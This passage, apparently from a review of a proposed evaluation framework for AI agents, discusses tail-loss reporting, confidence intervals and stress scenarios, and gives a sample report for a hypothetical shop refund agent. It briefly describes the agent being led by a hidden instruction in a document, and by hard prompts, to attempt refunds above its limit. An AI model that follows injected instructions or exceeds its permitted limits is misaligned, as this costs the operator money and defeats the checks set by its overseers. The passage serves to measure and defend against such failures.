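Srivastava would report tail loss (a quantile or a tail average) only where there is a defensible distribution of losses, and would otherwise give stress scenarios and upper limits. This prevents an evaluator from choosing a convenient distribution and presenting its tail as a measurement. Evaluators can still disagree about which distributions are defensible. Srivastava's formula for the tail average also has the same flaw as the one in *SHARP* when most losses are zero.

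The proposal includes an invented example of an agent that issues refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a hidden instruction in a document made the agent request a refund above its limit. None of 25 forced attempts to complete such a refund succeeded, but the upper bound on the success rate was 13.7%, above the 10% threshold the evaluators had set in advance. They therefore recorded the claim that the refund limit worked as "unresolved". After they added a separate check on the server, none of 60 attempts succeeded, and the upper bound fell to 6.0%. They could then support the claim for a restricted pilot.

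Even when no test fails, the conclusion can depend on the type of confidence interval. Srivastava says that 29 tests without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 10%, which is correct for a one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided interval used in the refund example gives an upper limit of about 12% for the same result, so it would not settle whether the rate is below 10%. Evaluators should therefore choose both the threshold and the type of interval before testing.

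R-BED has not been tested in practice, as Srivastava acknowledges. A complete record can also still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. R-BED's main advantage is that a reader can see which numbers come from measurements and which depend on assumptions.

### An example report

The following report is for a hypothetical agent that answers an online shop's customers and issues refunds. During a one-month pilot, staff checked a random sample of conversations for excessive refunds and leaks of customer data.

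| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | One fixed version of the model, its instructions and its payment tools |
| Specification | Refund no more than the shop's policy allows, and never more than $200; never show one customer's data to another |
| Number of uses | 60,000 conversations checked; 2 million expected per year |
| Excessive refunds | 240, or 0.40% (95% interval 0.35% to 0.45%) |
| Severity of excessive refunds | Average $25, standard deviation $30, largest $180 |
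| Average loss from refunds | 10 cents per conversation (95% interval 8 to 12 cents) |
| Tail average for refunds, worst 1% | $10 per conversation |
| Data leaks | None; 95% upper limit one in 20,000 conversations |
| Hard prompts | The agent attempted a refund above $200 in 30 of 2,000 tests, or 1.5% (1.1% to 2.1%) |
| Server's $200 limit | None of 600 forced attempts got through; 95% upper limit 0.5% |
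| Stress scenario: wrong refund policy for a day | $1.1 million, or $50,000 if the shop's daily spending cap works |
| Stress scenario: wrong customer records for a day | Data of up to 5,500 people exposed; no price assigned |
| Not tested | The daily spending cap; languages other than English; holiday sales; attached files; attacks lasting more than an hour; later versions of the model |

The worst 1% of the sample is 600 conversations, made up of all 240 with excessive refunds and 360 without a loss. The refunds exceeded the policy by $6,000 in total, so the tail average is $10 per conversation. This figure is defensible because it is based on 240 losses and the server limits the size of each refund. The report gives no tail average for the worst one in 100,000 conversations because the sample is expected to contain fewer than one such conversation.

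The average loss of 10 cents per conversation covers refunds but excludes data leaks, because the shop has not put a price on a leak. The pilot can't rule out a leak rate as high as one in 20,000 conversations, which would mean 100 leaks a year. If each leak cost $5,000, that rate would add 25 cents per conversation, more than twice the average loss from refunds.

In the first stress scenario, every conversation on one day (about 5,500) ends in an unjustified $200 refund, for a total loss of $1.1 million. The daily cap would reduce the loss to $50,000, but nobody has tested it. Until somebody does, the shop should plan for the larger loss.
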